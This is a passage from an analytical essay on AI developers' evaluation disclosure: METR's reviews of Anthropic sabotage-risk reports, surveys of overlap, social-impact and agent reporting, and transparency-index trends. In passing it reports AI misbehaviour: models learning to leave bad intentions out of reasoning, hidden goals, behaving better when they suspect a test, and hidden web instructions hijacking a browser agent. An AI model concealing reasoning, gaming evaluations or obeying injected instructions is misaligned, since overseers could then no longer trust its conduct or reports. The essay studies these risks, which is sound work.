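Simula also criticised Anthropic for a measure that reduced performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anthropic had changed this on 11 June, two days after release, by passing such requests to an Opus model, and had corrected the system card. Simula's summary did not mention the change. Later in 2026, Simula's *State of AI in Norway. "Evaluation is what makes us robust"* advised organisations not to treat system cards as independent assurance of safety, and to run their own tests before any high-risk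 use.

### What METR could judge from the unredacted draft

Stein-Perlman and Simula worked from public documents, but METR had much more information when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on an unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, written answers and interviews. METR rated 16 claims in Anthropic's report, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. It found no problem severe enough to change the report's main conclusion.

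METR had the unredacted draft, so it could judge what Anthropic had removed. The removed passages were short and mostly covered how Anthropic trains its models, filters their data and changes them between generations. METR confirmed that the public version marked every gap and that the stated reasons, commercial sensitivity and the danger of misuse, were genuine. Readers of the public version alone can't tell whether a marked gap hides something embarrassing.

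Only two kinds of removed information mattered to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, which helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability. The other was how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Without those details, readers had no good way to check that a report mainly about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the missing information, and Anthropic added some of it to the public version, including that METR had seen the estimate.

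METR's questions also exposed a mistake that nobody outside Anthropic could have found by reading the published text. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because Anthropic's staff look for bad intentions in that reasoning, and a model penalised in training for certain thoughts may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

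Partly for this reason, METR doubted that Anthropic could rule out hidden goals as confidently as it did. METR thought a model might learn to pursue a goal without ever writing about it, but considered this unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities.

METR could not verify the estimate of computing power. It wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had spoken to only one. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication, although METR reports that this led to no changes. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers, so the public has to trust its account of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

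METR's statement is close to what McCaslin and colleagues recommend for dangerous details, but it earns no credit under the FMTI's reproducibility rules. Readers who want to know whether the missing parts of a report matter will still find the statement more useful than code for a few public benchmarks.

METR's later reviews show why it helps to judge the evidence and the conclusion separately. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

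The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

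### Short omissions from long reports

Much of the information these reviewers found missing would take little space to add. Google DeepMind could have added the scores of human experts in one column, and Anthropic could have put the 14% in its executive summary. OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5 doesn't identify the dated version that OpenAI tested. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), an auditor with access to the model therefore can't determine which version produced the safety scores.

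Newer reports have the same kind of gap. Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how this changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the other results are too favourable. The 43% is precise, but readers can't use it without an explanation, which was also the problem with the biology scores that Stein-Perlman criticised.

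Such gaps are harder to find when the documents are long and few people read them closely. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and even *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post devoted to reading it, admits to skipping parts. When Stein-Perlman announced his second website, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), he knew of almost no other analysis of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. A careful reader of public documents can notice a missing threshold or a bad result on page 130, but finding an error in the underlying records, such as the miscounted survey answer, usually requires the kind of access METR had.

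Developers decide who gets that access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a public statement that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed no information important to its conclusions. But in September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as a first for an Anthropic model. If the institute was left out, it could not check before release whether the new model was still as likely to continue sabotage as Mythos 5.

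## Surveys that count which developers report which evaluations

Stein-Perlman, Simula and METR each read a few reports closely. Other researchers have surveyed what dozens of developers disclose about a single subject, in more depth than a 100-item index allows. Three of these surveys cover train-test overlap, effects on society, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement).

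### Train-test overlap in 2024

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined one flagship model from each of 30 developers. It included only developers that had published results on public tests, and it counted information available by 1 September 2024.

A developer passed if anyone could inspect its training data, or if it published specific overlap figures for public tests and clearly described its method. Removing test questions from the training data in advance also counted, as an implied figure of zero. The researchers did not judge whether a developer's method was any good. Nine developers passed:

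| Developer and model | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI: Pythia | Training data |
| AI2: OLMo | Training data |
| Together AI: RedPajama-INCITE | Training data |
| BigCode: StarCoder 2 | Training data |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 | Overlap for 6 of 8 public tests |
| Meta: Llama 3.1 | Overlap for 15 tests |
| Alibaba: Qwen2 | Overlap for 8 of 14 public tests |
| Writer: Palmyra X V3 | Overlap for 27 tests, with some found on 13 |
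| Apple: Apple Intelligence | Filtering for 12 of 24 tests |

Of the other 21, Google had said too little about its method and 20 had published no analysis. (Zhang and colleagues write in one place that 23 models fell short, but their own list contains 21.)

Three of the nine developers passed only because the researchers wrote to every developer that had scored zero. There must have been 24 of these companies and research groups, so about one in eight passed after being contacted. Writer ran the researchers' script on its training data, Alibaba added an analysis to its technical report, and Apple specified which tests it had filtered out.

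Zhang and colleagues had hoped that each developer would run the same script in private and send back only a score for each test question, so nobody outside would see the training data. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives.

### How developers measure overlap

Developers usually split each test question into every possible run of a fixed number of tokens, most often 13, and search the training data for each run. They differ in how they turn the matches into a number.

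Zhang and colleagues illustrate the choices with the 12-word sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics". It contains ten runs of three words. Suppose that three of them ("this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how") also appear in the training data:

| Measure | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Any match at all | At least one run matches | 100% |
| Share of runs that match | 3 of 10 | 30% |
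| Share of words inside a matching run | 7 of 12 | 58% |

A reader can't compare two developers' percentages without knowing which measure each used and how each searched for matches. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character stretches from each question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them matched the training data. If a fifth of a question's possible stretches were in the training data, three independent draws would all miss them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

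Text matching also misses some leaks, because a model may have trained on a translation or paraphrase of a question. Some matches are harmless, such as the alphabet written as a list or a stock phrase that appears in many law school admission questions. The researchers therefore prefer the word "overlap" to "contamination".

The main example from Zhang and colleagues shows that a published figure can mislead. OpenAI had reported no contamination on a set of programming problems, but a social media user later showed that GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap statistics would have made the contamination clear. But OpenAI was one of the few developers that published such statistics, so the example is a better argument for checking the methods behind them than for publishing them. Zhang and colleagues also describe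 OpenAI's programming result as state of the art, although OpenAI had reported a poor one.

Outsiders without the training data can only estimate how much it overlaps with a benchmark. They can give a model the opening of a test question and see whether it completes it word for word, or check whether it has memorised the order of the benchmark's questions. A developer could defeat these checks by training the model not to show signs of memorisation.

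The nearest later count is in the 2025 FMTI, where none of 13 companies earned the point for overlap. Twelve of those companies were also in the 2024 survey, and four of them (Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) had passed. At least part of this drop comes from the FMTI's stricter rule, which required figures for every capability test a developer reported. OpenAI and Alibaba would have failed that rule in 2024 as well. OpenAI's pass was also for an older model, because Zhang and colleagues scored GPT-4, released in March 2023, instead of GPT-4o, which had a system card but no research paper. Writer is the best evidence of a real decline, since it published figures in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

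### Social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored what developers published when they released 186 models between 2018 and September 2025. They compared this with 248 later sources, mostly outside studies and leaderboards. The researchers belong to the EvalEval Coalition, which studies evaluation practice, and some of them later wrote *Evaluation Cards*. They disclose that some of them had worked on models in the sample.

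Sixteen volunteers scored the documents on seven topics, using a scale of depth:

- **0:** no evaluation of the topic
- **1:** a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- **2:** a concrete result with little about the method
- **3:** enough detail to understand the evaluation properly or repeat it

On energy and financial cost, a developer could earn 1 just by naming its chips, since others can estimate costs from that. When two volunteers scored the same item independently, they agreed exactly on 85% of 390 items, about as often as the FMTI's scorers did in 2023 and 2024 with only two scores to choose from. A finer scale may therefore cost less reliability than the FMTI's designers feared, although it is easy to agree on a zero, and there were many zeros:

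| Topic | Release reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% |
| Financial cost | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

Google had the highest average of any developer, 1.30, but earned only one of the nine evaluation points in the 2025 FMTI. The two results can differ because the social impact average covers 15 Google models from several years and a different set of topics. xAI scored zero on every topic for all three of its models.

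Reuel and colleagues put the average score at 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outsiders. That comparison is unfair to developers because they got a zero for every topic they left out, while an outside study entered the sample only if it had evaluated one of the topics. Outside papers also had to be peer reviewed. The quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for the release reports alone, so the 0.77 presumably includes results that developers published later. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, between a vague mention and a bare result. Outsiders still gave more detail, but this gap is roughly half the gap between the overall averages.

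Outsiders also can't fill every gap. The researchers found no outside evaluations of working conditions, which usually require information only the developer has. They write that their statistical model confirms the difference between developers and outsiders on all seven topics, but their results show a clear difference on only six, because there was nothing to compare on working conditions.

### A decline with a late recovery

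Weighting the quarterly averages by the number of models gives these yearly scores for release reports:

| Year | Models | All seven topics | Bias | Sensitive content | Energy and emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

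Energy reporting fell furthest. Reuel and colleagues date that drop to after the third quarter of 2023, but most of it came earlier, and the 2024 average was slightly higher than the 2023 average. The overall score rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, its highest since early 2024. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so a few thorough reports could explain much of the recovery.

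The averages also depend on which developers released models each year. Chinese models averaged 0.31 and American ones 0.72, so a different mix of models could change the yearly average even if every company reported as much as before. Comparisons within one company avoid this problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These declines within companies are better evidence than the yearly averages that disclosure on these topics fell.

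Some of the decline may reflect later publication. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after release, and information on the environmental costs of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took between six months and a year and a half to appear. Such delays lower the release scores, and they matter to customers, who may already have chosen a model. Companies may also have moved their effort to other risks. Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so their figures would show only a decline if a developer replaced 10 pages on bias with 50 on weapons and hacking.

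They also interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at companies. The others came from non-profits, universities and a civil society group, and all ten were in North America or Europe. One company employee said that evaluations go ahead if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that the company was playing down bias because of the political climate. Another thought companies had stopped reporting on the environment because the subject had become sensitive. Several interviewees mentioned practical obstacles, such as a lack of good tests.

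These explanations are plausible, and the first resembles Wan and colleagues' conclusion about commercial incentives. But because the interview guide told interviewers to show people charts of the trends before asking for reasons, the answers are not independent evidence that reporting declined, though they can suggest why it did.

### AI agents

Many companies build agents by adding their own harness to somebody else's model, and customers can't learn from the model's system card how the finished product behaves. For example, security researchers found in 2025 that hidden instructions on a web page could take control of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. How well an agent resists such an attack depends partly on what its maker allows it to do without asking the user.

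Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. They chose general-purpose products that people can use without programming, and that either attracted wide public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. They used public documents, looked for information about the agent itself rather than its underlying model, and ran no tests of their own.

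| Disclosure | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although in a case study Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and the Google product. The three with documented outside testing, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers found no information on outside testing for 23 agents and don't explain how they classed the remaining four. One of those four may be HubSpot's Breeze, since HubSpot says a security firm tried to break into it but gives no methods or results.

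Eight of the 45 kinds of information concern safety, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. Platforms for businesses to build their own agents had the most gaps, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Makers of the business platforms tend to describe safety in terms of data security certificates and leave customers to set up many of the safeguards. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one.

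Few of the agents' developers published even capability results, whereas 12 of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI did. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their developers may feel that the models' published scores are enough to promote the agents. But those scores are a poor guide to how an agent with its own harness will perform.

A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They could also have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. Their rules exclude agents that developers use only internally, including those in METR's pilot assessment.

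The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), came out a year earlier. It found public results of developers' own safety evaluations for five of 67 systems (7.5%) and of outside evaluations for six (9%). The second edition's figures were higher, at 17% and 10%, but the number of agents with results from their developers was five both times. The first edition included 18 academic projects and many specialised tools, such as coding agents, while the second concentrated on prominent general-purpose products. This change in selection alone could explain the higher percentages.

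### Whether the surveys agree on a trend

Only Reuel and colleagues measured change over time with one set of rules. Zhang and colleagues counted only once, and the two editions of the agent index covered different kinds of systems, so neither survey can confirm a trend. The evidence of a decline therefore comes only from social impact reporting, though this reporting rose in the last quarter.

All the surveys found that gaps in reporting were common at the time. Developers gave no overlap information for 70% of models and published no results from their own safety tests for 83% of agents. For each of the seven social topics, at least half of the release reports contained no evaluation.

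These percentages cover different populations. OpenAI counts once in the overlap survey, through GPT-4, but 17 times in the social impact survey because it released many models. The agent index lists several of its products separately. Four of the nine developers that passed in the overlap survey did so by releasing their training data, and none of those four was in the 2025 FMTI. Applying Zhang and colleagues' rule to the current models of the same 30 developers would be a much better way to get a second measurement than comparing these surveys with each other.

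## Whether evaluation disclosure fell between 2023 and 2025

The average FMTI score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has "deteriorated", which may be true of transparency in general. But the averages are poor evidence of a change in evaluation disclosure, because much of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Only a few companies, above all Meta, clearly published less about their tests.

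### Why the three averages are not one series

The 2023 and 2024 editions share the same 100 indicators. In 2025, 55 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so companies mostly earned their points for different things. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 wrote their own reports, down from 74% in 2024.

The companies in the index also changed, and this had the largest effect on the average. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, which makes it possible to split the fall into parts:

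| Companies and year | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies, 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine scored in both years, 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies, 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change in which companies were scored. The five that dropped out averaged about 63 in 2024 and included the StarCoder group, which ranked first. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

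The average for the nine companies makes the change look a little better than it was for most of them, because IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16 while the other seven all lost points. The median fell from 55 to 41. A typical company scored lower in 2025, but the team had deliberately made the scoring rules stricter in several places.

### Six companies scored every year

Only six companies appear in all three editions:

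| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | +7.2 |

AI21 Labs's score rose sharply, from 25 in 2023 to 75 in 2024, but Bommasani and colleagues report the same 50-point gain, and The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency* also gives 75. For 2025, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but 46 and 31 elsewhere. The higher figures must be the final ones, because with them the 13 scores total 529, which matches the published average of 40.69. The lower figures would give an average of 40.23.

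All six companies gained points in 2024 and lost points in 2025. Their average rose by seven points over the whole period, but AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had the lowest scores of the six in 2023, account for all of that rise. The other four averaged 44.5 in 2023, 51.8 in 2024 and 38.3 in 2025. A reader interested mainly in frontier developers could therefore fairly say that scores fell, even though the six-company average rose.

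Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six developers in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. The index scored Llama 2 and GPT-4 in the first two editions, then Llama 4 and o3, so the drop in the two companies' scores reflects both new rules and new documents.

### The evaluation indicators, matched across the years

The overall scores say little about evaluations, which account for 14 of the 100 indicators in the first two editions and nine in the third. The topic scores come closer, though they also include points for descriptions and lists. For the same six companies, the shares of available points were:

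| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 67% | 90% | 42% |
| Risks | 33% | 60% | 43% |
| Mitigations | 37% | 43% | 53% |

Scores for capabilities fell by far the most, mainly because of the new rules. All six companies published capability results in 2025, but they lost points on the other three indicators in that topic. None reported train-test overlap, which the index had not covered before. Only AI21 Labs earned the point for reproducibility, and only three companies listed the capabilities they had deliberately trained for, where a general description used to be enough.

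The rise in mitigations is just as misleading. The 2025 edition added an indicator to that topic on preventing theft of the model, and five of the six companies earned the point. Without that indicator, the six companies' score on mitigations is 46%, almost the same as in 2024.

For a closer comparison, each old evaluation indicator has to be matched with its successor. OpenAI's scores, from Stanford CRFM's report on GPT-4 and its report on o3, show the effect on one company:

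| Indicators in 2023 and 2024 | Successor in 2025 | GPT-4, 2024 | o3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Capability results | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Capability reproducibility | Capability reproducibility, with code and prompts | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Results on unintentional harm, intentional harm and trustworthiness | Risk results | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Reproducibility of those results | Risk reproducibility, with code and prompts | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
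| Third-party risk evaluation | Pre-deployment evaluation by outsiders, and contracted risk evaluators | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Mitigation results | Effect of mitigations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigation reproducibility | Mitigation reproducibility, with code and prompts | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Third-party evaluation of capabilities, limitations and mitigations | None | 2 of 3 | – |
| None | Train-test overlap | – | 0 of 1 |
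| Total | | 8 of 14 | 4 of 9 |

OpenAI's share of the points fell from 57% to 44%, partly because the scoring became stricter. It lost the capability reproducibility point because scorers no longer assumed that anyone could repeat a standard benchmark. It failed one of the two indicators on outside testers because it did not disclose their terms and payments, which the old rule had not required. Its disclosure on risks improved. The scorers had found its tests of harm for GPT-4 too vague, but they accepted its results for o3. Any change in the reproducibility of its risk tests is harder to judge, because OpenAI had earned its old point by publishing the prompts for tests that the scorers did not otherwise accept.

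OpenAI published figures on train-test overlap for GPT-4 but none for o3, which was a real decline in disclosure. Its score did not drop as a result, because the first two editions gave no credit for such figures. Comparing scores therefore misses this decline, and it also counts declines that come from the scoring rules.

The stricter reproducibility rule also affected other companies. In 2024 the 14 developers together earned 62 of the 70 capability points (89%). Even if all eight missed points were for reproducibility, at least six developers earned that point. In 2025 two of 13 did. Anthropic was among those that lost it. It relied on standard benchmarks for Claude 4, which would probably have been enough under the old rule.

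Results for risk evaluation changed much less. In 2024, five of 14 developers earned the point for evaluating unintentional harm, and four earned the point for evaluating intentional harm. In 2025, the two points were merged into one, which four of 13 developers earned. The rules differ too much for an exact comparison, but these counts are not evidence of a general decline in disclosure.

### Where companies did disclose less

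Wan and colleagues looked for cases in which a company had once disclosed something and no longer did. Their main examples are:

- **AI21 Labs:** the size of its training data, and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of training
- **Amazon:** how it handles new versions of its models
- **Meta:** the number of chips used in training, its instructions for creating data, its training stages and objectives, and the behaviour it permits or prohibits in the model
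- **Mistral:** the model's weights
- **OpenAI:** its cloud provider, and how it enforces its usage policy

These mostly concern data, computing power and policies, and none are about evaluations. Some also result from the choice of model. For instance, Mistral submitted an open model in 2024, and the index scored the company on a closed one in 2025. The paper provides good evidence that companies withdrew information, but not that they withdrew information about their evaluations. One passage even describes a more direct disclosure of evaluations, as IBM now prints its risk results in its report instead of referring readers to other documents.

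Meta is still a convincing case of decline. It earned three of the five mitigation points for Llama 2, including one for measuring the effect of its mitigations, but none for Llama 4, not even for listing them. Its risk points fell from five of seven to one of five, with the remaining point awarded for listing risks. Stricter rules can't explain all of this, because a list of mitigations is easy to provide. Wan and colleagues add that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4. Stein-Perlman's review and the survey by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a decline, on dangerous capabilities and bias respectively.

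In a smaller case, Writer published overlap figures in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall FMTI score rose by 16 points over that period.

It is harder to tell whether Google's disclosure fell. Google earned only one evaluation point in 2025, but both the old and new rules require risk results by the day of release, and Google published its fuller results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks later. That delay was a failing for people who had to decide at launch whether to use the model, but the low score doesn't show that Google ultimately published less than it had for earlier models.

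### How much it matters who writes the report

The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged more than twice as many points as the others. They may have added information that no search would find, or they may be more open.

To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six items that are public by nature: the model's weights, the code to train and run it, a change log, terms of use, documentation for responsible use, and the model's visible reasoning. A company can't earn these points by giving the index team information privately, and the researchers were unlikely to miss anything a company had released. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, a much narrower gap than in the full index.

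That suggests that report writing explains a good part of the difference, but the test understates the gap because every company earned the points for a change log and terms of use. On the other four items, companies with their own reports averaged about 2.6 points and those without averaged about 1.5, or 58% as much. In the full index, the companies without their own reports earned 46% as much as the others. On this evidence, much of the gap reflects how open the companies are, apart from report writing. Neither percentage is precise, because one group has seven companies and the other has six.

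Who wrote a company's report probably matters less for evaluations than for most subjects, because developers already publish their results in system cards and launch posts. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model, which include all nine on evaluations. The median company earned two evaluation points if it wrote its own report and one if it didn't. Anthropic, whose report the team wrote, earned four, as many as OpenAI. But Anthropic engaged extensively with the team after seeing its draft scores, so its result doesn't reflect only what the team could find by searching.

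For the six companies scored every year, the change in who gathered the information mainly affects the rise in 2024. Researchers searched for it in 2023, but all six companies wrote their own reports in 2024, and new information added 14.2 points to the average across the whole 2024 index. This change can't explain much of the fall in 2025, since five of the six wrote reports again. Anthropic, the exception, lost five points, less than half the average loss.

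A report can be longer without being more open. Wan and colleagues note that companies now often write an explicit refusal where they used to leave a blank. In 2025, Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information for 33 indicators, and Google for 30.

### Five companies in three trackers

The other trackers can't settle whether disclosure fell after 2023, because the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index began only in late 2024 and the close reviews cover single documents or a short period. They are more useful as a check on how the FMTI ranks companies. The table compares its 2025 scores with the risk assessment grades that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025 and the risk assessment scores on Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch:

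| Company | FMTI, overall | FMTI, evaluations (of 9) | AI Safety Index, risk assessment | AI Lab Watch, risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | B | 44% |
| Google | 41 | 1 | C+ | 29% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 4 | B | 34% |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | D | 6% |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | D | 6% |

FMTI's evaluation points agree with the other two trackers better than its overall score does. OpenAI ranks below Google overall because it discloses almost nothing about its data and computing power, which the other two trackers' scores don't cover. On evaluations, Anthropic and OpenAI rank ahead of the rest in all three trackers.

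The indices disagree most about Google. Google has the same number of evaluation points as Meta and xAI on the FMTI, but it has a clearly better grade from the institute's panel and nearly five times their score on AI Lab Watch. The FMTI gives Google a zero for risk results that came too late or covered too few of its listed risks. A panel that judges conduct can give credit for tests that the company ran and described later. The FMTI's zero is more relevant to a customer on launch day, but it is a misleading description of how seriously Google tests its models.

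The FMTI also can't distinguish between companies near the bottom of its evaluation scale. Meta, xAI and Google each earned only one point, for publishing capability results, which almost every company does. The FMTI assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so it scored xAI on Grok 3 and gave no credit for the model card xAI published for Grok 4 in August. The institute's panel could consider that card in December but still gave xAI a D.

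Close reviews instead assess whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for gaps between their test results and their claims, though both had FMTI points for publishing the results. METR read an unredacted draft from Anthropic and mostly agreed with it. These reviews don't rank all five companies fairly, because reviewers can say the most about companies that publish or share the most, and can find much less to fault in a seven-page card.

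Agreement between the trackers is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they all rely heavily on the same system cards. The agreement also did not last, since by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had lowered Anthropic and OpenAI to a C+, the same grade as Google. The other two trackers do not cover IBM, which ranked first in the FMTI, so they cannot be used to check the index's highest score.

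### The index team's ties to industry and policy

The two Stanford centres that house the index have relationships with many of the companies it scores, including partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues state that none of these relationships affected the results, but they do not name the other companies or give the size of the partnerships. The 2024 paper's statement on such relationships covers only individuals, although that edition also scored Google and IBM.

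Several of the researchers have worked for companies in the index:

| Researcher | Declared tie |
|---|---|
| Kevin Klyman | Began a job at Google in October 2025 |
| Percy Liang | Researcher at Google until 2012, consultant to Microsoft until May 2023, co-founder of Together AI |
| Sayash Kapoor | Worked at Meta until December 2020 |
| Shayne Longpre | Interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, worked on projects linked to the StarCoder group in 2023 |

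Klyman's move is the most recent. The team finished the scores before he started the job, he took no further part in the project, and Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions. But companies were still contesting their scores in September, and the statement gives his start date but not when he accepted the job. Two older ties involve companies in the index. The StarCoder group came first in 2024, and that year's statement lists Longpre's work on related projects. Liang stopped consulting for Microsoft in May 2023, a year before the edition that scored the company came out, and both papers disclose the tie.

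The team's policy work is relevant to interpreting some comparisons. Bommasani helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as the 2025 paper notes. The paper reports that companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher than the others. Wan and colleagues believe the code had no influence on the 2025 scores, because it came out midway through their work. Without IBM, the gap falls to about four points. The team aligned the 2025 indicators on training data with the EU's official template for disclosing such data, so companies that comply with the law should find those points easier to earn in future editions.

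Nathan Lambert, who had criticized the first edition on EleutherAI's blog, reviewed the new indicators before the team used them. The AI agent that helped search for information ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, which was a possible conflict of interest because Anthropic was one of the companies searched. The agent found extra information on 13 indicators for Anthropic, exactly its average for the six companies.

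The evaluation scores show no sign that partners were treated better. Google earned one of nine points, and IBM earned seven. The scorers were lenient about IBM's mitigations, but they were also lenient with AI21 Labs and Writer, which Wan and colleagues do not name as partners. The scored reports are public, so readers who distrust a decision can compare IBM's answer with the rule and with other companies' answers.
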